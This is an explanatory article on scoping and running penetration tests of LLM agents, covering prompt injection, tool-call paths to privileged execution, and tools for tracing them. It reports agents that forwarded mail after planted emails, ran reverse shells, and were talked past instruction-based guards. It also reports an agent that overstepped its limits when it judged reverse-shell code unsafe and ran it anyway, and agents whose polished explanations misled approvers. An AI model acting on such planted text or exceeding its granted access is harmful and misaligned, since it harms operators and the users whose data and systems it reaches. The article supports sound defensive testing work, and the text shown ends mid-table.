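# Scoping Penetration Tests of LLM Agents: Finding Where Model Output Reaches Privileged Execution

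## Penetration tests, LLM agents and the step from text to action

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, in which hired testers try to find out how a real attacker could get in and how much damage they could do. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as security testing in which assessors mimic real-world attacks to find ways round a system's security features. A vulnerability scanner reports possible weaknesses, whereas a penetration tester exploits a weakness to confirm it and usually looks for several that together give more access than any one alone.

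An LLM agent is a program that lets a large language model choose actions, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or running a command. Testing an agent means attacking a system that contains one, while testing with an agent means using one to carry out the attack. The two can overlap, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found red-teaming tools that use one AI system to attack another.

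### Scope, rules of engagement and permission

Before any attack begins, the client and testers agree on the scope, which defines what the testers may attack, and the rules of engagement, which define how they may do it. That division comes from *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which working testers wrote from experience. For a network, the scope is mostly a list of address ranges and host names, along with an exclude list of systems the testers must leave alone. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a payroll database that the client considers too critical for a particular kind of test.

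The rules of engagement cover the rest: working hours, permitted techniques, whether testers may create or change files, how they store data they find, whom they call if something breaks, and when they must stop. Scarfone and colleagues say at least the test team leader and the client's senior management should sign them. PTES has a separate "Permission to Test" document, which the client must sign before testing starts.

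Without permission, the same acts are a crime in many places. Britain's main statute, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised when the person neither has the right to control it nor has consent from someone who does. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, rising to ten for unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed authorised access, and thereby obtain information from a "protected computer", which includes any computer used in interstate commerce or communication.

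Neither statute requires written consent, but the signed document lets a tester prove afterwards that consent existed and what it covered.

Some countries are more permissive of unsolicited testing. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) cites campaigners for reform of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, who list eight jurisdictions that protect security professionals, including Germany, Portugal and the United States. Portugal protects researchers only if they act solely to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately, do no harm, and delete any data within ten days of the fix. The British government has announced plans to reform the act through a National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. Commercial testers have little reason to rely on such protections because they can ask the client for permission.

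The client can consent only for what it controls, though. PTES requires separate permission from third parties that host any part of the target, and Scarfone and colleagues likewise expect the owner of an outside network to agree in writing. This issue comes up early with agents, because they often act on mail services, code hosts or payment providers that the client only rents. The British offence also requires *causing* a computer to do something, and that wording looks broad enough to cover a tester whose planted text leads an agent to act on somebody else's system.

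### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. The ordinary program around it is the harness. In OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a post about the company's coding agent, the harness is the part that supplies the core loop and the logic for executing actions. One pass through that loop goes like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It joins the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any emails, documents or web pages that the task has brought in. Each way for text to enter is an input channel.
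2. The model writes text. This model output may be an answer for the user, or it may contain a tool call, a structured passage that names a function and gives its arguments.
3. The harness parses the output. If it finds a tool call, it applies whatever checks the developer wrote.
4. A function runs. It reads a file, say, or sends a message.
5. The harness adds the function's result to the prompt, and the model runs again.

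The loop stops when the model writes an ordinary message instead of a tool call. OpenAI counts everything from the user's request to that closing message as one turn, which can include many rounds of model output and tool calls. The closing message is often the least important product of the turn. A coding agent may end with one line about the file it added, while its real output is the changes on the user's machine. The harness also sends the conversation history with each new message, so a sentence from a web page read in the first round can still affect what the model writes much later.

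Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". To access a file or send a message, the model emits a structured request, code runs the operation, and the result is returned to the conversation. That code may run in the developer's own application or on the model provider's servers, and the difference matters for permissions.

Even if the model behaves erratically, all its effects on the world pass through particular places in ordinary code, which a tester can find and read.

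### Six lines of an agent

Suppose a company has an agent that helps its support staff with customers' tickets. Stripped down, the harness might look like this:

```
1  ticket = helpdesk.fetch(ticket_id)
2  output = model.complete(instructions + history + ticket)
3  call   = parse_tool_call(output)
4  if call.name in ["read_log", "restart_service"]:
5      result = run_as("ops-account", call.name, call.arguments)
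6      history.append(result)
```

Line 1 is a *source*, a point where text from an input channel enters the program. Anyone who can file a ticket controls that text. Line 5 is an *execution call*, a point where a value causes an effect, which program analysts call a sink. Other examples are shell commands, database queries and payments. The route from line 1 through the model to line 5 is a *path*.

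The model divides the path into an *upstream half*, from the ticket to the model output (lines 1 and 2), and a *downstream half*, from the output to the execution call (lines 3 to 5). A tester needs repeated trials to find out whether a ticket can get the model to write a particular tool call. Reading the code is enough to find out whether that call, once written, reaches line 5, and for six lines like these it would take less than an afternoon.

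Line 4 is a *guard*, a check or limit on the path. It allowlists tool names but ignores the arguments, so the harness will pass on a model's request for any log file or service. What happens then depends on the *authority* of the execution call, meaning what `ops-account` can do given its credentials, its network access and any sandbox around it. The same line 5 can do little harm if the account can only restart one print server, but serious harm if it administers every machine the company owns.

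Whether execution is privileged also depends on who influences the text. A customer has no right to restart the company's services, so when the text comes from a customer, line 5 is *privileged execution* because it runs with authority that the customer lacks. An administrator who could restart the service by hand gains no extra authority by typing the same request.

Line 6 makes the tool result a second source. Log files tend to contain text from outsiders, such as the name a visitor typed into a web form, and line 6 carries that text into the next prompt.

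### Prompt injection and MCP

Prompt injection is text in an input channel that makes the model follow instructions its operator did not give. It works because the operator's instructions and untrusted text reach the model as one stretch of text, and the model does not reliably keep them apart. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, distinguish direct injection, where the attacker controls part of the user's input, from indirect injection, where the attacker leaves instructions in a web page or document that the agent later retrieves. According to *AI security testing*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), the attacker in an indirect injection is typically not the current user of the system. That user may be an employee with wide access who does not know anything is wrong. Kim and colleagues also describe an attack that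 needs no instructions: the attacker supplies a false value, for instance in a financial field, and the agent uses it as it would any other. A tester who checks only whether the model disobeys its operator will miss this attack.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting tools to agents. A program called an MCP server offers a set of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The harness fetches that list, puts the descriptions into the prompt, and forwards the model's tool calls to the server. This lets a developer add a third party's tools without writing new code for each one. For the tester, an MCP server belongs at both ends of a path, because its functions can be execution calls and its descriptions and results are input channels. Whoever runs the server can therefore influence the model. Kim and colleagues list malicious instructions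 in tool names and descriptions as a separate attack. OWASP also advises testers to combine AI testing with conventional application testing, because an MCP server may have conventional vulnerabilities such as SQL injection.

### Why an agent is hard to scope

The client of a web application test can count the targets. PTES includes a questionnaire for this, with questions on how many applications, login systems, static pages and dynamic pages the test will cover. A tester can price the work from the answers, and both sides know when it is finished.

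Listing the tools in an agent's harness is a useful start, and it is about as easy as listing the pages of a website, unless outside servers supply the tools and can change them. Websites and agents both accept unlimited inputs, but they differ in how a request leads to the code that runs. On a website, a request to the refund page runs the refund code. In an agent, whether the refund tool runs, for what amount and after which other tools depends on text that the model writes at that moment, and the same prompt can produce different text on the next run. Kim and colleagues make this one of their main contrasts between agents and traditional software, whose workflows are largely pre-programmed. A single tool on the list can also cover a very wide range of actions, since a tool that runs shell commands can do anything its account may do on that machine.

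Agents differ in how hard they are to scope. Kim and colleagues rate them on seven dimensions, including who defines the workflow and which tools the agent may use. At the middle level, a developer fixes the sequence of steps and the tools are known in advance, so the agent is perhaps not much harder to scope than a web application. At the most flexible level, the model plans its own steps and may use arbitrary tools, so a list of endpoints is little help in deciding what to test.

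OWASP recommends that, before attacking anything, testers list the agents, tools, data sources and trust boundaries, along with every surface through which outside text can enter. This list identifies where each path from text to action starts and ends. The scope then has to specify whose text could reach which execution call, through which channel and with what authority. This keeps the scope finite even though the model can produce infinitely many outputs.

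Old scoping mistakes do more harm in tests of LLM agents. *Technical and Political Boundaries of Security Assessments*, a practitioner's essay, attributes many bad scopes to budgets. One team pays for a test of web applications and another for a test of network services, so the tester cannot follow an attack from the first into the second, as a real intruder would. An agent that reads customers' email, queries a sales database and opens tickets with the operations team crosses several such boundaries in one turn.

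Clients may also want to leave a path out because a guard already covers it, but the evidence for most guards is thin. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, collected 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard proposed against it. Only 278 had been directly assessed, and 32 of those showed strong coverage. These figures don't measure how well any one client's allowlist works, and it may work perfectly well, but they are a good reason to keep the guarded path in scope and test it.

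## Which execution calls are privileged, and what limits them

### What consumes the text

Which model output is dangerous at an execution call depends on the program that reads it. A semicolon is ordinary punctuation in an email, but in a shell it separates commands. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, sort attacks on LLM web applications by the component that receives the model's output. They conclude that the model usually gives attackers a way to reach an existing weakness in a database, template engine or browser, rather than creating a new one. Testers can therefore use what they already know about those components.

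The classes below cover most of what agents do. The two right-hand columns show why knowing the class doesn't settle the risk.

| Execution call | What consumes the text | A version that does little harm | A version that does serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell or process launch | The operating system | Lists files in an empty, disposable container | Runs on a machine that holds deployment keys |
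| Code interpreter | A language runtime or template engine | Does arithmetic, with no files or network | Shares an internal network with production services |
| Database query | The database engine | Reads a public product table | Reads payroll, or deletes rows |
| Browser rendering | The reader's browser | Displays plain text | Runs a script in an administrator's logged-in session |
| File write | The file system, then any program that opens the file | Saves a report in a scratch folder | Changes a startup file on a developer's laptop |
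| Outbound request | Another server | Fetches a weather forecast | Reaches an internal admin service, or carries a secret out |
| Business action | A payment, mail or personnel system | Drafts a refund for review | Pays the refund |
| Message to another agent | Another model's prompt | Reaches an agent that only summarises | Reaches an agent that deploys code |

Developers often give agents a shell because one general tool saves them from writing a separate tool for each task, according to *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a July 2026 post by NVIDIA's AI Red Team. Routine commands are risky too. Installing a software package or running a project's tests executes code that came with the package or project, so an attacker who controls that code can run anything.

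Code interpreters can also appear in unexpected places. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong et al., 2026) describes a flaw in Langroid, a framework for building LLM applications. The model wrote a table calculation into a field that the program evaluated as code, which could let an attacker run commands on the host. Template engines, which fill in the blanks in a prepared page, have the same problem if a program uses the model's answer as the template itself.

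The limits on a database call depend largely on whether the developer or the model writes the query. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends parameterised queries, in which the developer writes the query in advance and the database treats the model's output strictly as a value. Parameterisation no longer helps when the model writes the whole query, and the account's permissions become the real limit. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a chatbot from earlier research whose account could reach every table and run any kind of statement, even though the person typing was an outside visitor. Prompt instructions against destructive statements did not reliably stop attackers, who could get round them with prompt injection.

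Browser rendering is unusual because scripts in the model's output run with the reader's authority. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report a case from DeepSeek's chat interface in which the model's reply contained a script that could read the user's login token when the browser displayed the reply. If an application saves such a reply as a ticket or report, the script runs for whoever opens it later, possibly an administrator. An attack may not need a script, because some chat windows automatically load images from addresses in the model's reply, and the model can write private data into the address.

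An agent's outbound requests leave from its server, which can often reach internal addresses that an outsider cannot. To study this, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a small web application, TicketOracle, and tried five attack scenarios on seven models. Susceptibility varied substantially between models, so swapping the model can change a test's result even if the code doesn't change. They constructed this attack by analogy with documented ones, so it shows what is possible but not how often it happens.

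Business actions are hard to catch with a scanner because the tool calls are well formed. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a personal assistant that summarises incoming mail using a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker, even though the plugin works as its developer intended.

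A message to another agent enters that agent's prompt, so the receiving agent's authority limits what the message can do. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists spoofed messages between agents among its ten risks. A chain can also fail without a forged message. In one OWASP scenario, a general-purpose chatbot passes its replies directly to an extension that also offers administrative functions to a more privileged model, and one reply causes the extension to shut down for maintenance.

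Ma and colleagues give some idea of how often these classes appear in published vulnerabilities. They collected 2,888 records affecting 230 open-source AI components listed on Huntr, a site that pays for reports of security flaws. Five researchers reviewed the records by hand and excluded 2,772 as unrelated to LLMs. The remaining 116 make up the LiLCVE dataset. Of these, 41 can be exploited only through something the model does. The other 75 are in LLM software but can be exploited without the model. One example is a file-path flaw that an ordinary web request can reach.

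Of those 41, 20 involve code or expressions that the model generated, 7 involve generated database queries, 7 involve the model's choice of tools or arguments, and 4 involve unsafe rendering. The other 3 are in code that parses or dispatches model output. Ma and colleagues give the tool-call parser in vLLM, a program for running models, as an example. The parsing step on line 3 of the support agent's harness can therefore be an execution call too.

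Twenty-one of the 41 vulnerabilities are rated critical, the highest severity. This is a larger share than among the other vulnerabilities examined, but the paper gives two inconsistent sets of figures for the difference. The dataset contains no private, in-house agents, so finding only seven cases of tool misuse is weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

### Text that runs later

Line 5 of the support agent restarts a service as soon as the harness reaches it, but a file write may have no visible effect for days. NVIDIA describes agents that have no command tool, only tools for reading and writing files. An attacker who gets such an agent to change a shell's startup file, a version-control setting or the agent's own list of MCP servers can still execute code, because a different process later acts on the file. The log shows a successful save, and the code may not run until a developer opens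 a terminal the next morning.

In *deferred execution*, another system later runs what the agent wrote, with that system's privileges rather than the agent's. The agent's account may be able to write to only one folder, but if that folder is a code repository, a build server may run its contents with credentials for publishing the product. The agent never holds those credentials, so a tester who looked only at its account would rate the write as minor.

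For each place an agent can write, the client and tester need to know what reads the files there, when, and under which account. A two-week test will probably miss a job that runs once a month unless the client agrees to trigger it early. A file that the tester planted and forgot may run after the test has ended, so the rules of engagement should specify who removes test files and how they confirm the removal.

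### Account, credentials, network, sandbox and persistence

In the same post, NVIDIA's AI Red Team names four failures that it typically saw in the agents it exploited over the previous six months. The agents did not control who could use them, had tools that allowed arbitrary code execution, could connect freely to outside servers, and could see secrets in plain text. The agents NVIDIA assessed ranged from simple coding tools to always-on assistants, and most were connected to a chat service. Because the findings describe only agents that the team exploited, they don't show how common these failures are among all agents.

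The missing access control matters for scoping because it lets more people influence the text. NVIDIA found agents that held one employee's credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network.

A call's privileges start with the *account* it runs under. OWASP gives the example of an extension that only needs to read data but connects to the database with an identity that can also insert, update and delete. In another OWASP example, a tool meant to read one user's documents logs in with an account that can open every user's. Coding agents often have a powerful account by default. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* notes that many developers turn on auto-accept, so the agent works with the developer's full permissions and little oversight.

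*Credentials* can extend an agent's authority well beyond the account it runs under. The NVIDIA team found access tokens in code repositories, configuration files, command histories and environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts). Developers commonly put secrets in environment variables to keep them off the disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the developer's own code runs in the container, but an agent that can run commands there can print them. An attacker may then use a stolen token from another computer, where none of the agent's guards apply.

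*Network egress* means the connections a system can make to the outside. Without limits on it, an attacker can open a reverse shell, a connection from the agent's machine to the attacker's that gives the attacker a command line. Where agents had strict limits, the NVIDIA team had to do everything through the agent, which was slower and less reliable because the agent would start refusing and they had to restart sessions. The limits did not prevent leaks, though, because the team coaxed several agents into printing credentials in the chat window, which no network rule would block.

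A *sandbox* limits what a program can access, and *persistence* is whether its effects outlast the session. Even a cache can matter here. Velida's *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents* examines Biotrackr, a chatbot Velida built to answer questions about personal health data. Its sessions share one cache, so one session could receive a result that another had fetched. This is fine with a single user, but it would leak data in a version with thousands.

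Reading data, like calling the support agent's restart tool, can be privileged for one user and not another. Suppose a company's reporting agent uses a database account that can read every table, including payroll. A query for last month's salaries is privileged when a warehouse supervisor asks for it, but not when a payroll manager does.

If a payroll manager asks the agent to summarise a supplier's email, and the email contains instructions that lead the agent to query salaries, that query is privileged even though the manager is logged in. A scope that covers only what each logged-in user can do would miss this case.

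### OWASP's names for these risks

A client may ask for a test "against the OWASP Top 10". Three OWASP categories cover most of these execution calls. Improper Output Handling, fifth on the 2025 list for LLM applications, is a failure to check model output before passing it to another component. OWASP's examples involve shells, code evaluation, database queries, browsers, file paths and email templates, where text can be treated as code, markup or a file location.

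Excessive Agency, sixth on the list, covers damaging actions that result from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output. OWASP traces it to tools that do more than the task needs, permissions that are too broad, and high-impact actions that nobody independently approves. The mail assistant falls into this category, as would an agent that issues a refund by following instructions in a customer's message.

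Unexpected Code Execution is entry ASI05 in the separate list for agents that Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduced in December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as agents generating or executing unsafe code or commands without proper isolation or review. Velida explains that the entry focuses on what happens to the machine afterwards, such as an attacker taking over the host, keeping access to it or escaping a sandbox. A planted startup file seems to fit best under this entry. Insecure communication between agents has its own entry, ASI07.

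One flaw can fall under all three categories. If a customer's ticket leads an LLM support agent to run a shell command on the company's server, the harness failed to check the model's output, the tool could do more than its job required, and unsafe code ran on the host. The categories are useful for labelling findings but poor for defining a scope, because none of them identifies a particular path in the client's system.

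The labels also change between editions. OWASP (2026) published a new list for LLM applications on 3 August 2026. The security vendor Invicti reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that Excessive Agency rose to third place and Improper Output Handling dropped to tenth. Invicti attributes the drop to other risks becoming more urgent. The definition of Improper Output Handling grew, however, to include chat windows that automatically fetch outside resources and terminals that act on control codes in the text. A vote by practitioners accounts for three quarters of the ranking and data on recorded incidents for the rest, so a client can't use it to determine which risk is greatest in its own agent.

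In the 2026 edition, LLM05 means Data and Model Poisoning. A contract that promises to test for LLM05 should therefore give the year.

### Two proprietary agents under test

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests that the team carried out at IBM Research in 2025 to find out whether proprietary agents, which have stricter coding standards and formal reviews, have the same weaknesses as open-source ones. Both products had familiar weaknesses, though two tests can't establish how common those weaknesses are.

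The first product was an assistant for fixing bugs on GitHub, a site where developers store code and discuss problems in posts called issues. When a repository's owner puts a special tag on an issue, the assistant sends the issue's text and comments, with a copy of the code, to one or more agents, which look for the bug and suggest a fix. If editing is switched on, other agents write patches, a judging model picks one, and the assistant posts it as a comment or a proposed change for a developer to approve. The testers had the source code and a separate copy of the system to attack.

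They considered two attackers, a *contributor* who can read the code and open issues but not change anything, and an *owner* who can change the code. A contributor has to wait for an owner to tag the issue, which the owner may do in good faith. A patch to the repository is privileged when a contributor's text shaped it, but not when an owner's did, because an owner can already change the code. Running commands on the assistant's own servers is privileged for both.

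When the error report in an issue did not match the code, the assistant often treated the report as correct, which gave the contributor a lot of influence. An attacker could invent an error and get the assistant to alter its working copy to fit, and that copy then affected the fix it recommended. The assistant also gave detailed replies to failed injections, and because the service was public, an attacker could practise on a private repository before trying a valuable one. One possible goal that Eykholt and colleagues list is a supply-chain attack, in which the patch does no immediate damage to the repository and harms only other software that uses its code.

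Both attackers could also reach the servers. The assistant's terminal tool accepted only certain commands, but some of those commands have little-known features that start other programs. The testers used these features to run arbitrary commands, then opened a reverse shell from the container. The container was poorly isolated and could reach internal resources, including cloud storage with copies of subscribers' repositories.

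The second product let users build chatbots from a library of tools and publish them at a public address. The attacker was a user of the platform, and Eykholt and colleagues asked whether the tools gave that user more access than the platform intended. They left deliberately malicious chatbots out of scope, since anyone can build one and doing so doesn't reveal a flaw in the platform.

Two tools, a Python interpreter and a builder for custom tools, ran unrestricted code because the platform's developers expected users to add safeguards before putting a chatbot into production. When the testers asked for code that would open a reverse shell, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The tool builder also had a debugging screen that ran the user's code without involving the model, so any safety training in the model had no effect there.

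Users of this platform had permission to run Python, so only the access their code gained by running in the container was privileged. The container had unrestricted outbound access and held security certificates and details of internal services. Some stored data also persisted from one container to the next, so one user might have been able to read what another had left behind.

These tests are more than a year old, and the GitHub assistant ran on open models of that time. Newer models may follow fewer planted instructions, but that would not fix a leaky container or a command with a hidden feature, which are flaws in ordinary software.

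### Whether a guard takes a path out of scope

After the tests, Eykholt and colleagues asked the developers what protection they had relied on. The developers named user approval, lists of permitted and forbidden commands, and the security of the existing cloud infrastructure. A client could easily give any of these as a reason to leave a path out of the test.

The GitHub assistant's allowlist shows how such lists can fail. Its developers started from commands that agents often used in benchmark tests, a selection based on usefulness rather than safety. They removed the commands they considered dangerous and banned certain options on the rest. For one command, they banned an option that starts other programs but missed a similar one. The check for forbidden commands also did not run if a command matched the allowlist, so an attacker could append a forbidden command to a permitted one.

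Longer lists of rules create other problems. Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. Its allowlists apply at several levels, from the whole installation down to one tool, with complicated rules about which level takes precedence. Users can write a policy that is valid but doesn't match what they meant, so an automated audit won't catch the mistake.

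A path protected only by an allowlist of commands should therefore stay in scope. Allowlisting arguments can be much stronger. For example, one of Biotrackr's tools accepts only a date, and all twelve of its tools only read data. A tester can check this in the code within minutes and spend the remaining time checking whose data each date returns.

*Human approval* can fail in a less obvious way, when the approver doesn't see everything the agent will read. The GitHub assistant's developers held that an owner who tagged an issue was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub's formatting lets an issue contain text that is invisible on the page, and the assistant read the raw version.

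The approval also came too early. The owner tagged the issue before the model had written anything, so the approval covered an input and not an action. OWASP recommends approval at the action itself, for example in the function that posts a message. Even then, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, agents' confident and polished explanations have misled people into approving harmful actions. A path with an approval step therefore stays in scope, and the approvers become part of the test. The client has to decide beforehand whether they will know that a test is under way.

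The first thing to check about *sandboxes* is whether the agent has one. The assistant's developers assumed that their cloud infrastructure was safe because it had hosted other applications without trouble. Those applications offered fixed functions, whereas the agent could run new code in response to a stranger's text. Monitoring raised no alarm at the agent's malicious activity, which came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

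Eykholt and colleagues recommend running agent code under an account with few privileges, restricting the files and system functions it can use, allowing outbound connections only to named destinations, and removing secrets and unnecessary programs from the container. They also recommend logging the agent's intermediate steps, which the products they tested did not always do.

The agent must also be unable to change its sandbox. OpenClaw normally runs with its user's privileges, and its main session runs outside the sandbox by default. Eykholt and colleagues point out that an injected instruction could in theory make OpenClaw edit its settings and switch off its defences. NVIDIA advises enforcing network limits with controls the agent cannot access, though it has an interest in this advice because it makes a sandbox, OpenShell.

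When an execution call runs in a good sandbox, the tester still tries to reach the call, then checks what is available inside the sandbox and whether anything there gives access to systems outside it. If a cloud provider runs the sandbox, trying to break out needs the provider's permission as well as the client's.

The guard NVIDIA's testers encountered most often was an instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model reviewing the inputs or outputs. They regularly got past these guards by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system, and one agent wrote and ran a reverse shell for them. A guard that depends on a model's judgement therefore doesn't justify excluding a path from the test.

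Permissions enforced by the system that receives a request are the best reason to shorten a test. Eykholt and colleagues recommend deciding access from the user's identity, the sensitivity of the data and the current task, because a fixed role is too coarse for an agent that acts on untrusted text. Simpler permissions also help a great deal. If the reporting agent's database account can read but not write, the database rejects every change, whatever the model produces. The tester can check that permission directly and then drop the account's write paths from the test, without getting the model to attempt a write.

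## Tracing model output through the code to an execution call

When the client provides the agent's source code, a tester can trace the downstream half of each path, from model output to an execution call. The tester aims to find every execution call in the program and learn which ones model output can reach and what guards are in between.

### Working backwards from the call

It is easier to start at the execution call than at the model's reply. A reply can spread all over a program, into logs, chat windows and the next prompt, and most of those places are harmless. Execution calls are fewer, and many have well-known names that a text search will find. The procedure goes like this:

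1. List the execution calls. A search finds the standard functions that start a process, evaluate code, query a database, open a file or send a web request. Business actions take more reading, because no standard list contains a company's own `issue_refund`.
2. Take one argument of one call and find the line that set its value. If that line copies another variable, follow that variable. If the value came in as a parameter, go to every place that calls the function and carry on from there. Many programs put a wrapper around a dangerous function, and some put a wrapper around the wrapper.
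3. Stop at a constant, meaning a value the developer typed in, or at model output. If the value comes from somewhere else, such as a web form, the path doesn't run through the model and belongs with the conventional application test.
4. Write down every guard on the way, with its file and line and exactly what it compares.
5. Repeat for the other arguments. The name of a command may be a constant while its options come from the model.

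Tracing the support agent from earlier takes a minute. Line 5 passes `run_as` a constant account name, a tool name and the tool's arguments. The tool name and arguments come from the model's reply, which line 2 stores in `output` and line 3 parses. The allowlist on line 4 checks only the tool name, so the tester records a guarded path for the name and an unguarded path for the arguments into the same call.

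The trace then has to continue into `restart_service`, the function that `run_as` starts, because the impact of the missing check depends on what that function allows.

### Three functions with the same command

Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, compares three agent tools that contain the same command. Versions for the support agent might look like this:

```
def restart_a(service):
    run_command("restart " + service)

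def restart_b(service):
    service = "print-server"
    run_command("restart " + service)

def restart_c(service):
    if service not in ["print-server", "mail-relay"]:
        return "refused"
    run_command("restart " + service)
```

A search for `run_command` returns three identical lines. In `restart_a`, the trace leads back to the parameter `service`, which the harness fills with whatever the model wrote. The function joins that text onto a command line, so if a shell reads the result, the model may be able to do much more than choose a service. In `restart_b`, a constant overwrites the parameter, so the trace ends there. In `restart_c`, the model's text reaches the command only if it is exactly one of two names.

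`restart_b` could still cause harm, though. The model's output can't change which service restarts, but it still determines whether and when the restart happens, so a customer who gets the model to call the tool every few minutes could keep the printers down all day. Tracing arguments won't reveal this because no value passes from the model to the command. The tester should also record any call the model can trigger that does damage whatever its arguments are.

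The allowlist in `restart_c` works because it compares the whole value and because nothing alters `service` between the check and the command. The order of these steps matters. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in gpt-engineer, an open-source tool that lets a model edit a codebase. The program checked that every file path the model chose began with the name of a workspace folder, but it did so before the operating system resolved the path. A path could therefore begin with that name and then climb back out of the folder. In the paper's demonstration, a model-written path created a file in the administrator's home directory. This call would have looked safe to a tester who recorded only that a path check was present.

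### Taint analysis and the model's reply

Taint analysis is an automated version of the same trace. The analyst supplies a list of sources, where untrusted values enter, and a list of execution calls. The software marks every value from a source as tainted and then spreads the mark through the program by a few rules, which Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, write out:

- Assigning a tainted value to a variable taints the variable.
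- Storing a tainted value in part of an object taints that part, and anything that later reads it.
- Passing a tainted argument to a function taints the matching parameter inside it.
- A tainted return value taints the variable that receives it.
- An object assembled from several values carries the mark if any of them does.

The software reports a path if a marked value reaches an execution call. It would report `restart_a` but not `restart_b`. It would also report `restart_c` unless it recognised the `if` as a guard.

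Standard code analysis tools lose track of untrusted data when it passes through a language model. In an ordinary web application, every step from the form field to the database is in the code. An agent sends its prompt to a model, often on another company's servers, and gets text back, but no assignment in the code connects the prompt to the reply. The tools treat this like a request to any other outside service, and they don't mark the reply as untrusted unless someone has written a rule for it. As a result, software that would flag a customer's text going directly into `run_command` can miss it once a model has rewritten the text.

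The usual fix is to declare the model's reply a source, as He and colleagues did. This makes the trace possible, but a reported path then covers only the half after the model's reply.

### LLMSmith and TaintP2X

LLMSmith, an early tool of this kind, traces function calls rather than values. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, used it on frameworks, the libraries on which developers build LLM applications. (RCE is remote code execution, in which an outsider runs code on someone else's machine.) LLMSmith starts from a function that runs code, searches for files that mention it, and works out which functions in those files call it. It repeats the search on the callers until it reaches a function meant for application developers. Liu and colleagues then checked each chain of calls by hand.

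LLMSmith works backwards from the execution call, and it took about four seconds on LangChain, a framework with more than 1,600 Python files. An existing tool that tried to map every call in LangChain produced nothing in 24 hours.

The final version of the paper, from October 2024, reports 51 chains in 11 frameworks and 20 vulnerabilities, of which the developers confirmed 17. It also gives two false-positive rates, which apparently measure different things. The 2.0% rate matches one wrongly extracted chain out of 51, and the 13.7% rate matches the seven chains that Liu and colleagues could not use to run arbitrary code. In some of those seven, the path through the code was real, but the model could not control the arguments or a guard contained the result. Auto-GPT had two chains but no vulnerability because it ran the code in a separate container.

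Liu and colleagues then attacked 51 applications and succeeded with 17. They broke into 14 of the 24 whose source code they had, and three of the 27 whose source code they didn't have. Nine of those 27 couldn't execute code, so access to the source doesn't explain the whole gap, but the gap is still a fair argument for giving testers the source. The applications and models date from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones.

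TaintP2X follows values from model calls to execution calls. It starts from a list of 97 functions that call a model, and uses a language model to recognise wrappers that developers wrote. Its list of execution calls has 236 functions. Finally, it uses a language model to discard paths where the prompt is fixed text or where a check along the way looks effective.

He and colleagues tested it on 35 known vulnerabilities and found 27. LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz, which tests running agents, found 7. Neither could analyse all of the cases, so the comparison partly reflects how many cases each tool could handle. They then scanned 4,772 public projects and reported 101 paths in 75 of them. Of those paths, 74 ended in running code or commands. They sent 40 reports to developers, who confirmed seven. He and colleagues said they did not submit the other findings because the impact was low, an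 advisory already existed, or the code was only for tests and demonstrations.

Without the filtering step, TaintP2X flagged 263 candidates, of which 95 were real. With it, the tool flagged 114, of which 78 were real. The filter removed most of the false alarms but also 17 real paths, so a tester who uses a model to shorten a list of candidates should probably sample what it discarded. The remaining false alarms included process launches that bypass the shell and paths that a check blocks at runtime.

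### AgentSecGraph

Cui's paper describes AgentSecGraph, a tool that collects the evidence a reviewer would want about an execution call and attaches it to the call, without trying to decide whether the call is vulnerable. Cui writes this *security context* for an operation *o* as seven parts, C(o) = ⟨R, S, D, T, P, G, E⟩. Cui ran the tool on 67 public agent repositories with 37,542 source files, and it found 23,866 candidate operations in 65 of the repositories.

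| Part | What it records | Result for the 23,866 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| R, agent relevance | How the operation is connected to an agent | Explicit framework evidence for 749 (3.14%) |
| S, source provenance | Where the value comes from | Same count as D |
| D, dependency | Whether that value can influence the operation | 9,821 (41.15%) |
| T, trust boundary | Whether a less trusted value reaches a more trusted part of the system | Same count as D |
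| P, privilege | What authority the operation has | No evidence for any candidate |
| G, guards | Checks that may limit the operation | 3,075 (12.88%) |
| E, external effect | What kind of effect it would have | All, because the type of operation determines it |

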